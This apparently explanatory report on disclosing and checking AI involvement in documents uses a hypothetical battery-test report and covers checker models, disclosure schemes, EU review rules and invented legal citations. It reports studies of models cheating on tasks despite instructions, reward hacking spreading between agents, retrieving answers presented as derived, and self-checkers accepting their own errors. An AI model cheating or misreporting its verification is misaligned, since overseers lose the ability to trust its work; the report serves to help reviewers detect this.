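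The sources the model could read often matter more than its version. The invention rates above are for models working from memory, and Topaz and colleagues think that reliable access to a database could turn many of the failures into valid references. A disclosure should therefore name the files the model had and link each claim to its source.

A model with access to the web or to code has to guess less, but it can also take shortcuts. MIRI reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. Looking up an answer is fine for a footnote, but it would be a serious problem if the battery company presented a retrieved figure as an independent calculation of how hot the pack should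 get.

Instructions can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent overall, but four models cheated more. The company's statement that it told its tool to be honest is therefore weak evidence that the tool was honest. The board should ask to see the instructions and ask whether the company tested them on the model it used.

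Reviewers also need to know whether the model answered one question or worked alone for hours. A person can correct an answer before asking the next question, while an agent may build an afternoon's work on an early mistake. If the company tells the board that its agent checked its own work, the board learns little about whether the work is good. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working through a command line checked their work 99.53 per cent of the time after forming a complete solution. Many errors survived these checks, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected.

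If several agents worked on a report, the disclosure should say so and state whether they could read each other's work, because agents can pick up bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94 per cent went on to cheat, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 per cent still did.

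### The battery report with and without the logs

Suppose 80 of the 100 claims in the battery report are readings and descriptions of the tests, and the other 20 are references and comparisons with published standards. The board's threshold for checking a claim is still 5 per cent.

In one version, the engineer gives the model the test logs but not the standards or earlier papers. The model gets 1 per cent of the 80 claims wrong and 25 per cent of the other 20.

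In the other version, the engineer types a one-line request and the model writes from memory. The model has no record of these tests, so suppose 75 per cent of the 80 claims are now wrong. The other 20 are no more likely to be wrong than before, because the model was already writing those from memory.

For comparison, suppose the company had provided the logs but used a weaker model that makes twice as many errors.

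| How the company made the report | Expected errors in the 80 | Expected errors in the 20 | What the board should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the logs | 0.8 | 5 | Check the 20 |
| With the logs, weaker model | 1.6 | 10 | Check the 20 |
| From memory | 60 | 5 | Send the report back |

With these invented figures, using the weaker model doubles the errors but doesn't change what the board should do. Changing the inputs does, even though both versions made with the stronger model could carry the same label. Even without a disclosure, the board might discover the problem with the report written from memory, since three random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding an error. The report made with the logs is harder to judge, because most of it is sound and nothing on the page distinguishes the 80 claims from the 20.

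The model's name would matter more if one model's error rate on the logged claims were above the threshold and the other's were below it. For references written from memory, the name matters less than one would expect from the wide range of error rates, because even the lowest invention rate in the biomedical test, 10.2 per cent, is above 5 per cent. If the rates carry over to battery research, the board should check such references no matter which of the 26 models supplied them.

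### When another model checks the draft

Agreement between two models would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether models do this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs with trusted labels. The models were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together.

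If two models are each wrong 8 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64 per cent of questions. With a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8 per cent. When one model makes a mistake, there is then a 60 per cent chance that the other makes one too. Researchers can express this as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

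For the three models, this gives 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The judges had to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, which resembles checking a claim against a source. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent.

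Different models also often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a multiple-choice law test picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Using a checker from another company may help less than it seems. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and panels that combined them with leading models did no better than the best three-model panel.

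Having a model check its own work usually helps less than having a different model check it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking by a different model family brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted 71.0 per cent of their own wrong answers. In a further test that hid the source of each wrong answer, a model's odds of accepting it were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own.

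The difference could change the board's decision. In the earlier example, a second model approved 95 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. Suppose a model checking its own draft approves just as many true claims, but its odds of approving a false one are higher by the factors Jin and colleagues measured. For a claim that starts with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong:

| Checker | False claims approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error after approval |
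|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 40% | 2.4 | 4.5% |
| The same model, odds 2.32 times higher | 61% | 1.6 | 6.6% |
| The same model, odds 8.53 times higher | 85% | 1.1 | 9.0% |

The claim falls below the board's 5 per cent threshold only if the different model approves it. The factors come from small medical-imaging models, so a company should measure its own checker by planting known errors in a draft and counting how many the checker catches.

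Whether models favour their own writing is less clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a health benchmark, while the Llama family showed no strong preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) attributes much of the effect to stronger models giving better answers, though harmful bias persisted where the judge did badly on the task. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that only 51 per cent of earlier examples remained statistically significant once they allowed for such weaknesses in the judge.

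Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text in 21,828 choices by older models. But the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges. A checking model from another company might therefore still judge a draft too generously because a model wrote it.

A disclosure should identify the checking model as precisely as the drafting model, and state whether the checker had the logs and what it was asked to do. Hiding the draft from the checker may not be enough to stop it from repeating the draft's errors. When Jin and colleagues asked models to answer again without seeing their original wrong answer, the models repeated it or gave a compatible one 79.0 per cent of the time. Narrow questions about what the image showed worked better. For the battery report, the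 company could ask the checker only for the highest reading in the temperature log, then have an ordinary program compare that number with the draft.

### Brand prejudice and outdated names

A company might object that naming its tools could prejudice the board, which might distrust a sound report because it dislikes the developer, or read a report less carefully because it admires the developer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can also bias AI checkers in both directions. A developer's name is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the biomedical test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 per cent of responses, while the company's two open-weight models invented 78.6 and 89.2 per cent of theirs.

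This is a good argument against disclosing only a product name. It is weaker against disclosing a full version name after a list of the inputs, because the inputs give the reviewer a better basis for judgment than the brand. A company can also withhold the drafting model's name from an AI checker while giving it to the board.

A model's name can become more useful as researchers test older models, although tests may not yet cover a new one. The newest model in the biomedical test came out in May 2026, so a board reading a report drafted with a November model would have no figure from it. Topaz and colleagues tested GPT-4o, one of the models behind Deloitte's in-house platform. It gave a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1 per cent of responses, and listed the authors correctly in only 29.8 per cent of those. These figures give a reader good reason to check every footnote the platform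 completed, although they don't transfer directly, because Deloitte's footnotes were on law and policy and its staff had supplied a source list. A board that keeps version names on file can also trace the affected reports if someone later finds a fault in one version.

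## At what stage AI was used, and how much

A board that knows the model, its instructions and its files still needs to know what the company used the model for. Given the same logs, the same model could correct the report's spelling or choose which tests the report describes. AI can help frame the question, find and select evidence, analyse it, or draft, translate or edit the text.

### Errors at each stage

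Each stage can introduce errors that leave the finished pages looking normal:

| Stage | Possible error in the battery report | How the board could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The model's test plan leaves out charging below freezing | Know which tests such a pack needs |
| Finding and selecting evidence | The model misses an older paper on fires in similar packs | Search the literature separately |
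| Analysis | The model includes a disconnected sensor in an average | Repeat the calculation from the log |
| Drafting | The model writes "passed" for a test with no record | Ask for the record |
| Translation | A foreign supplier's "must not exceed 45 degrees" becomes "should not" | Read the original |
| Editing | "About 61 degrees" becomes "61 degrees" | Compare the versions before and after |

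Errors of framing are especially hard to spot because every statement in the report can be true. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measured who shaped the goals of the work in 638 logs of real chatbot conversations. The models did only 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping. They rarely set the overall aim but contributed more of the detailed requirements, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. An engineer who decided to test the pack for overheating might likewise have let the model choose the temperature range.

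A model that searches for evidence can miss much of it without citing anything false. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven AI research agents looked for older papers on how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The best agent missed about half of the 19 references that experts had chosen. GPT-5.5 found only 38.9 per cent but invented no references, so a reader who looked up its citations would have found every paper.

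The tools' omissions are partly predictable. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared several tools with a hand-built review of 102 articles about a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The tools found most of the important articles, but they found some publishers' work far more readily than others' and recent articles more often than older ones. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) adds that AI-generated reviews tend to exclude books and chapters. The board could ask whether the battery company searched for books and chapters separately.

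Errors of analysis are easier to find if the company supplies the data. Suppose nine sensors read 60 degrees and a disconnected tenth recorded zero. A model that averages all ten will report 54 degrees, and anyone with the log can redo the calculation. But even a correct average could be the wrong measure, since a single overheated cell can start a fire. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, draw a similar distinction for AI-assisted proofs in information theory, the mathematics of communication. They want authors to report separately how they checked the calculations and how they checked the reasoning that connects those calculations to the theorem. An error in any essential step of either can invalidate the result.

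When a model drafts text, it may add unsupported claims, such as the 20 in the battery report, or weaken the author's position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let some of them use a model. Heavy use led to a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side. A draft can also leave things out, and reviewers often don't notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors.

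A reader who has only the translation cannot see translation errors. Where the document states a safety limit, the company could print the original sentence beside the translated one, so that anyone who knows both languages can compare them.

Even editing, which seems the safest stage, can change what a sentence means. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models student essays with an expert's comments and asked for several kinds of edit. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. A careful reader would notice the contradiction.

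Changes in certainty are easier to miss. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them small, paraphrase single scientific findings. Between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty than to lower it. These rates are rough, because another model judged the changes and human judges agreed only weakly with one another. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that human writers exaggerate too, inflating around 30 per cent of the scientific findings they cover in the media.

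An AI checker may approve an edit that changes a passage's meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one such edit in each of 80 passages, for example by turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly accepted 12 of 73 passages as having the same meaning when nothing else had changed, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded the surrounding text. A checklist of things to look at, such as qualifications and frequency, cut this to 1 of 78, but Gemma 4 31B still accepted 19 of 80.

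### The share of AI-written words

Suppose the board receives two reports of 8,000 words each. In report A, an engineer checked every number in the results table against the logs, and a model wrote the 7,600 words around that table (95 per cent of the report). In report B, engineers wrote everything except 240 words (3 per cent), in which a model estimates how hot the pack would get if one cell failed. The board's decision depends on that estimate.

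If the model misdescribed the table in two places, and each error adds 200 minutes to the board's later work, report A's errors would add 400 minutes. If the estimate in report B has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the board counts approving a dangerous pack as a loss of 10,000 minutes, the average loss is 1,000 minutes. Yet report B contains only about a thirtieth as much AI text. The board could also find report A's errors by comparing the text with the table, but to check report B it would have to redo the estimate.

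Tian and Narayanan point out that in mathematics, even a short lemma (a result proved on the way to a larger one) may deserve prominent disclosure if it overcomes the main obstacle to the theorem. They also argue against splitting credit between people and AI by percentage. A percentage could measure time, text, proof steps or originality, and each would give a different number.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes how a group of scientists used an AI system to write a report on the weakening of a major system of Atlantic currents. They kept 93.9 per cent of the AI draft, but contributed 58.3 per cent of the final report. Someone could use either figure to describe the AI's share, but neither would reveal the two most consequential corrections, which changed very few words. The scientists rejected a statement that there was "full scientific consensus" on the weakening, and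 lowered the stated confidence that humans were causing it from medium to low.

### When the amount matters

The amount of AI text matters when it exceeds what anyone could have checked. If it takes 10 minutes to trace a claim to its source, an engineer can trace 48 in an eight-hour day. A company that says one engineer checked all 100 claims in a report in a day must have used a faster method or skipped at least 52 of them. If its model produces 50 such reports, tracing every claim would take one engineer about 104 working days. The board can do this calculation if the company discloses how many claims came from the model and how many hours people spent checking them.

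The number of times a model has rewritten a document also matters, because errors accumulate. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using reversible edits. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again, which should have restored the original exactly. After 20 steps, three of the best models available in spring 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but its score fell from 96.8 per cent after two steps to 80.9 per cent after 20. Most of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of document.

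Repeated paraphrasing can also change how certain a claim sounds. In the medical test by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. If a model revised the battery report many times, somebody should compare the final version with the logs rather than with the previous draft, which may already contain errors.

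### Four disclosure schemes

Several groups have proposed standard ways to describe AI involvement. To compare them, suppose the engineer gave the model detailed instructions and the test logs, then checked the 80 claims based on measurements but not the other 20, which were references and comparisons with standards. The head of testing signed the result. A useful disclosure would direct the board to the 20 claims the engineer didn't check.

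The AI Attribution Toolkit, described in IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, is a questionnaire that generates a short or long statement, much like a Creative Commons licence. Users state how much of the work people and the AI each did, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The battery company would answer that the AI did most of the writing and produced new text, and that the head of testing approved it. From those answers, the board would learn who to hold responsible, but not which claims to check.

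The toolkit's question about relative effort is also hard to answer consistently. In an IBM survey, 155 of the company's workers generally gave a human more credit than an AI for equivalent work. The project description, *aiattribution/aiattribution.github.io*, calls the toolkit a research prototype and presents self-reporting as a first step.

In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) replaces a single overall amount of AI use with six scales. Form covers changes to an existing text, from spelling to restructuring. Generation covers how the text was produced, and Evaluation covers how people or software reviewed it. Intent distinguishes correction, rewriting, new content and conceptual support. Control covers who directed the work, and Traceability covers how well someone could reconstruct it. If the company kept its prompts, the code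 for the battery report might be F0 (nobody reworked the draft), G3 (a model wrote it from a detailed prompt), E2 (a person reviewed part of it), I3 (the purpose was to produce new content), C3 (the AI did most of the work with human approval) and T2 (the prompts are available).

The board cannot tell from "part of it" which part is meant. Xexéo allows separate codes for each section or paragraph, so the company could show the board where to look by giving the measurements E3, for full human review, and the references E0, for none. But if the engineer had reviewed nothing, every section would have the same code, because none of the six scales covers whether the model had a source. Xexéo mentions "source grounding" as a possible addition.

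Xexéo also warns that so many scales can cause fatigue and false precision. The paper is itself an example, since it rates its own traceability as T2 in one place and T3 in another.

The AI Provenance Passport, which Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'*, proposes for scientific publishing, does cover the model's inputs. It has six domains:

| Domain | Entry for the battery report |
|---|---|
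| System identity and access conditions | Full model version and date, used through the company's own account |
| Stage, task and autonomy | Drafted the whole report from an engineer's instructions |
| Input and data exposure | Received the test logs, but no standards or earlier papers |
| Output disposition | The company kept the draft unchanged |
| Human verification and responsibility | An engineer checked 80 claims against the logs and left 20 unchecked; the head of testing signed |
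| Integrity, privacy and reproducibility controls | The company saved the instructions, files and original output |

With the entries on inputs and verification, the board could go straight to the 20 claims. Mohiyeddini suggests a short public summary, a machine-readable version, and restricted evidence for auditors, with more detail where the AI's part was more consequential, autonomous or risky. Nobody has yet shown that the passport works in practice, and Mohiyeddini calls for trials to measure its cost and check whether authors complete it accurately.

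The World Conference on Research Integrity is developing a standard for disclosing AI use in journal articles. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), the draft for its July to October consultation, proposes that authors disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgment, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. This includes use that affects meaning, interpretation or results. Authors would choose from 18 categories of task, such as literature search, translation and drafting.

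The battery company would have to disclose that it used AI for drafting, but that category alone would not let the board distinguish the 80 claims from the 20. The board would also need a detailed description of the checking. Weaver and colleagues are still asking whether to require a description, and their sample statements range from an account of who compared what with which source to a general assurance that the authors reviewed everything, which would not help the board.

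### What to leave out

A complete history of a document would make the few facts a reviewer needs hard to find. Only material facts about AI involvement need to be reported, meaning those that could reasonably change what the reviewer does. Weaver and colleagues suggest a similar test, which asks whether a reader or reviewer in the same field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to assess the work.

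The battery company can leave out that a model suggested the title or chose the colours of a chart, but it must disclose that the model wrote 20 claims without seeing the sources. The company also has to judge what is important enough to disclose by how much the board has at stake, which may be more than the company does.

Repeated minor uses of AI can add up until checking becomes worthwhile, so Weaver and colleagues tell authors to consider the cumulative effect. They reject a percentage threshold because there is no single clear way to calculate the percentage.

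Their draft generally exempts spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting that do not affect meaning. Authors can't tell whether a task is exempt from its name alone, since Claude Haiku reversed a comparison while correcting grammar. Deloitte's staff might have considered their work on citations exempt because the firm regarded it as "publishing related".

A safer approach is to use ordinary software to compare the text before and after editing, and to look at every changed number, unit, name and qualifier. If the model changed only commas and spelling, the company can leave the editing out of its disclosure. If the model completed a reference or turned "about 61 degrees" into "61 degrees", the company should check the change, then undo or disclose it.

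### When authors can't reconstruct what happened

Many authors could not complete any of these forms accurately. Someone who has spent a week exchanging drafts with a model may not remember who suggested what. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with and without AI. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations with a model, the participants' ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that a model can also influence goals and judgments through suggestions and clarifying questions, which makes the model's contribution hard to separate from the person's in the finished work.

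Companies can avoid some of this by keeping records as they work. They can save conversations instead of relying on memory, and authors can mark passages as they write them. The mathematics paper *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025) does this with coloured bars in the margin. Where the contributions are too intertwined to separate, Tian and Narayanan recommend describing in general terms what the people and the AI each did, and listing any decisive contributions that the authors can still identify.

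The board mainly wants to know whether each claim has support, and an engineer who has forgotten who wrote "61 degrees" can still look for the reading in the log. If the engineer can't find a source, the company can tell the board, which can then investigate the claim or disregard it.

Tracing claims doesn't work for framing, because a test that nobody ran leaves no claim to trace. A saved conversation might show that the model proposed the temperature range, but *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that such a record cannot determine who is responsible if a judgment shaped by AI causes harm. Before opening the report, the board can protect itself by listing the tests it expects to see.

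## Who checked the document, and how

A person who checks the finished draft can correct mistakes from any earlier stage. But a company can truthfully write "reviewed by a human" whether an engineer traced every figure to a log or a manager only scrolled through the pages.

### How many errors are left

Suppose 10 of the 100 claims in the battery report start out wrong. The catch rate of a review is the share of the errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, and it determines how many are left:

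remaining error = initial error × (1 − catch rate)

The board still needs 10 minutes to check a claim, and each error it misses still takes up 200 minutes, so its threshold is 5 per cent.

| The company's review | Catch rate | Wrong claims left | Average loss if the board checks nothing | Cost of checking all 100 | What the board should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | 2,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes | Check |
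| A skim | 20% | 8 | 1,600 minutes | 1,000 minutes | Check |
| A comparison with the sources | 80% | 2 | 400 minutes | 1,000 minutes | Skip the check |

If a draft starts with 10 errors, a review has to catch more than half of them before the board can safely skip its own checks. The review has to catch a larger share if the draft is worse. For example, if a model wrote references from memory and got 25 per cent wrong, a review that caught 80 per cent of the errors would only just bring the rate down to 5 per cent.

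Extra readers help less than one might expect. If each one catches 20 per cent of the remaining errors, it takes four readers to get below five errors. This assumes that they don't all overlook the same errors and that nobody "corrects" a claim that was right.

A catch rate is an average, so you may not be able to tell from it that some claims went unchecked. If all 10 errors are in claims that the engineer skipped, the catch rate is zero, however carefully she checked the other claims.

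### The European definition of human review

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers text that an organisation generates or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation must disclose that the text is artificial. Apart from some law-enforcement uses, it can omit this disclosure only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

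The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) define human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

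The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. This makes sense for AI text, because an invented reference can look perfectly correct on the page.

Spell-checking and grammatical correction do not count as review under the guidelines. They almost never catch invented references, since the titles are usually spelled correctly. Cursory approval doesn't count either, nor does an editorial policy alone. Automated review doesn't count because the exception requires a person to engage with the substance. One of the Commission's examples is a website where a second AI system edits the articles and a human editor then checks only the grammar.

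If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. Nobody has reviewed the new wording, and even a grammar correction can change the meaning. The guidelines are less clear about light polishing. One sentence covers any AI reformulation after sign-off, but the next refers only to "substantive" intervention, so a cautious publisher should finish all AI editing before the review starts.

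Whoever holds editorial responsibility must be ultimately legally responsible for publication, and the public must be able to find their identity and contact details easily. For example, a listed company's AI-generated sustainability report can qualify for the exception if its compliance staff have reviewed it.

The Commission defines review as an activity and does not require a particular result. An engineer who catches 80 per cent of the errors and one who catches 20 per cent could both meet the definition if each examined the substance and checked facts. An unlabelled text may therefore have had a genuine review and still contain many errors.

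The definition also leaves out most documents that boards, auditors and managers read. Text counts as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, which excludes internal documents and professional correspondence. The battery company would not need a label on a report it sends only to the board. The board can still adopt the Commission's definition in its own rules for applicants.

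### Commitment 4 and the EU icons

Organisations can sign the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to help show that they comply with Article 50. Some of its commitments apply to organisations that publish AI text. Under Commitment 4, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures they use for review.

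Commitment 4 expressly does not require signatories to document each review, though they may keep fuller records. A publisher could therefore claim the exception for an article without any record that a person had examined it. If someone later finds an invented quotation, the publisher can show its policy but may not be able to show whether anyone followed it.

For text that does need a label, the Code offers three free icons. One has "AI" with "GENERATED", for fully generated content, and another has "AI" with "MODIFIED", for content AI has partly changed. The third has only "AI", so publishers can add their own wording or an interactive layer. Publishers may also use an equivalent label of their own. In user tests in several EU countries, people found the designs with an explicit word such as "modified" clearer.

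Official statements differ on what the labels are for. The drafters write in the Code that disclosure is not meant to inform people about "the trustworthiness of the content". But the European Commission's web page introducing its guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, states that knowing about AI content will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI".

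An AI label can indirectly help reviewers tell whether anyone checked a document. AI text needs no icon if someone has reviewed it and a publisher takes responsibility for it, so an icon on a news article suggests that nobody reviewed it properly, unless the publisher chose to label it anyway. A missing icon is harder to interpret, because the publisher may have used no AI, reviewed the AI's text or ignored the law.

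### How well people check AI output

People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises earlier research on two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

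The material a checker can compare the text with makes a difference. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which people judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and others had an explanation written by a language model.

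The paragraphs and the explanations both made people faster. People given the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those given the full article, but people given the AI explanations missed more errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, so people might have missed fewer errors if the explanations had pointed out weaknesses. Still, an engineer who checks the battery report should have the relevant lines of the sensor log in front of her, rather than a model's account of why the draft is right.

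Doctors often review AI drafts, with varying results. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a catch rate of about 88 per cent. Misheard words often make no sense, though, so they may be easier to catch than a plausible invention.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 AI drafts included the plausible but false statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to establish how often reviewers catch such errors, but the result fits the Commission's requirement that reviewers know the subject.

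Omissions are particularly hard for reviewers to catch because there is nothing on the page to correct. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* includes a 2026 evaluation of 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two contained hallucinations, and 25 left out relevant information. A doctor who traced every statement in the summaries to its source could find the hallucinations but not the omissions. To find the omissions, she would need to start from the patient's records and check whether each important fact appeared in the summary.

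In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. A survey can't show how often they do this or how many errors they find.

### Time and trust

Careful checking takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects:

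catch rate = 1 − e^(−time spent ÷ average time needed to find an error)

Suppose an engineer needs an average of 5 minutes of searching to find an error in a claim. She has to spend about 8 minutes on each claim to catch 80 per cent of the errors, but a little over 1 minute to catch 20 per cent. For 100 claims, that is more than 13 hours compared with less than two. The formula assumes she searches equally well throughout, which people may not manage late in the day.

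Lijo uses the formula to work out how much someone should check to minimise the total time lost, including time lost later to missed errors. Lijo finds that a better AI model doesn't necessarily lead to fewer errors in the finished work. Someone who knows the AI has improved will check less, and in Lijo's basic model the two effects cancel out exactly until the AI is good enough to need no checking. If the battery company switches to a more accurate tool, its engineers will probably finish sooner, but the board can't assume that the report will contain fewer errors.

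Overestimating a model's accuracy can waste more time than underestimating it. In one of Lijo's examples, a worker who thinks a model is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes on a task, but the extra errors raise the total time lost by 33.5 minutes. A worker who underestimates the model by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers that checked short financial briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when he told it the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but Lijo cites a study of consultants that fits the pattern. On a task chosen to be difficult for the AI, consultants who used it were faster than those who did not,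 but 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

A company can reduce overreliance by changing the order of the work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people relied less on an AI recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. The engineer could read the peak temperature from the log and write it down before looking at the figure in the draft.

Some automated checks may catch more errors than a hurried person would, but the Commission does not count them as human review. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that checks AI answers against medical guidelines and corrects them. The test started with 284 confirmed hallucinations and ended with 32 wrong answers, or 1.7 per cent of the total. At most about half of the checker's objections were right, so a person might still have to separate real errors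 from false alarms. The battery company should disclose such a check with its measured catch rate, separately from any claim of human review.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers have strong reasons to check what they sign. They are personally responsible for it, even if someone else wrote it, and a judge can punish them. Even so, many have signed filings that cite cases an AI system made up.

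The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It had reached 2,334 cases when the ABA Journal profiled him on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore misses any fake that nobody noticed. A barrister keeps a separate list in Britain, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported in October that confirmed and suspected cases there had reached 100.

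The number of recorded cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered", and he mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. If he is right, the decline is not evidence that lawyers have become more careful.

People without a lawyer filed most of the American documents. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 587 involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of those 587. Dollar amounts, which mix fines with orders to pay the other side's costs, were available for 158 of the 587, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. In June a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months,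 and wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their filing. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI.

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound, so these figures can't give a catch rate. But they are a reason not to treat a signature as evidence that someone checked the document, even when the signer risks a fine. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules. The judge sanctioned two of them but not the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

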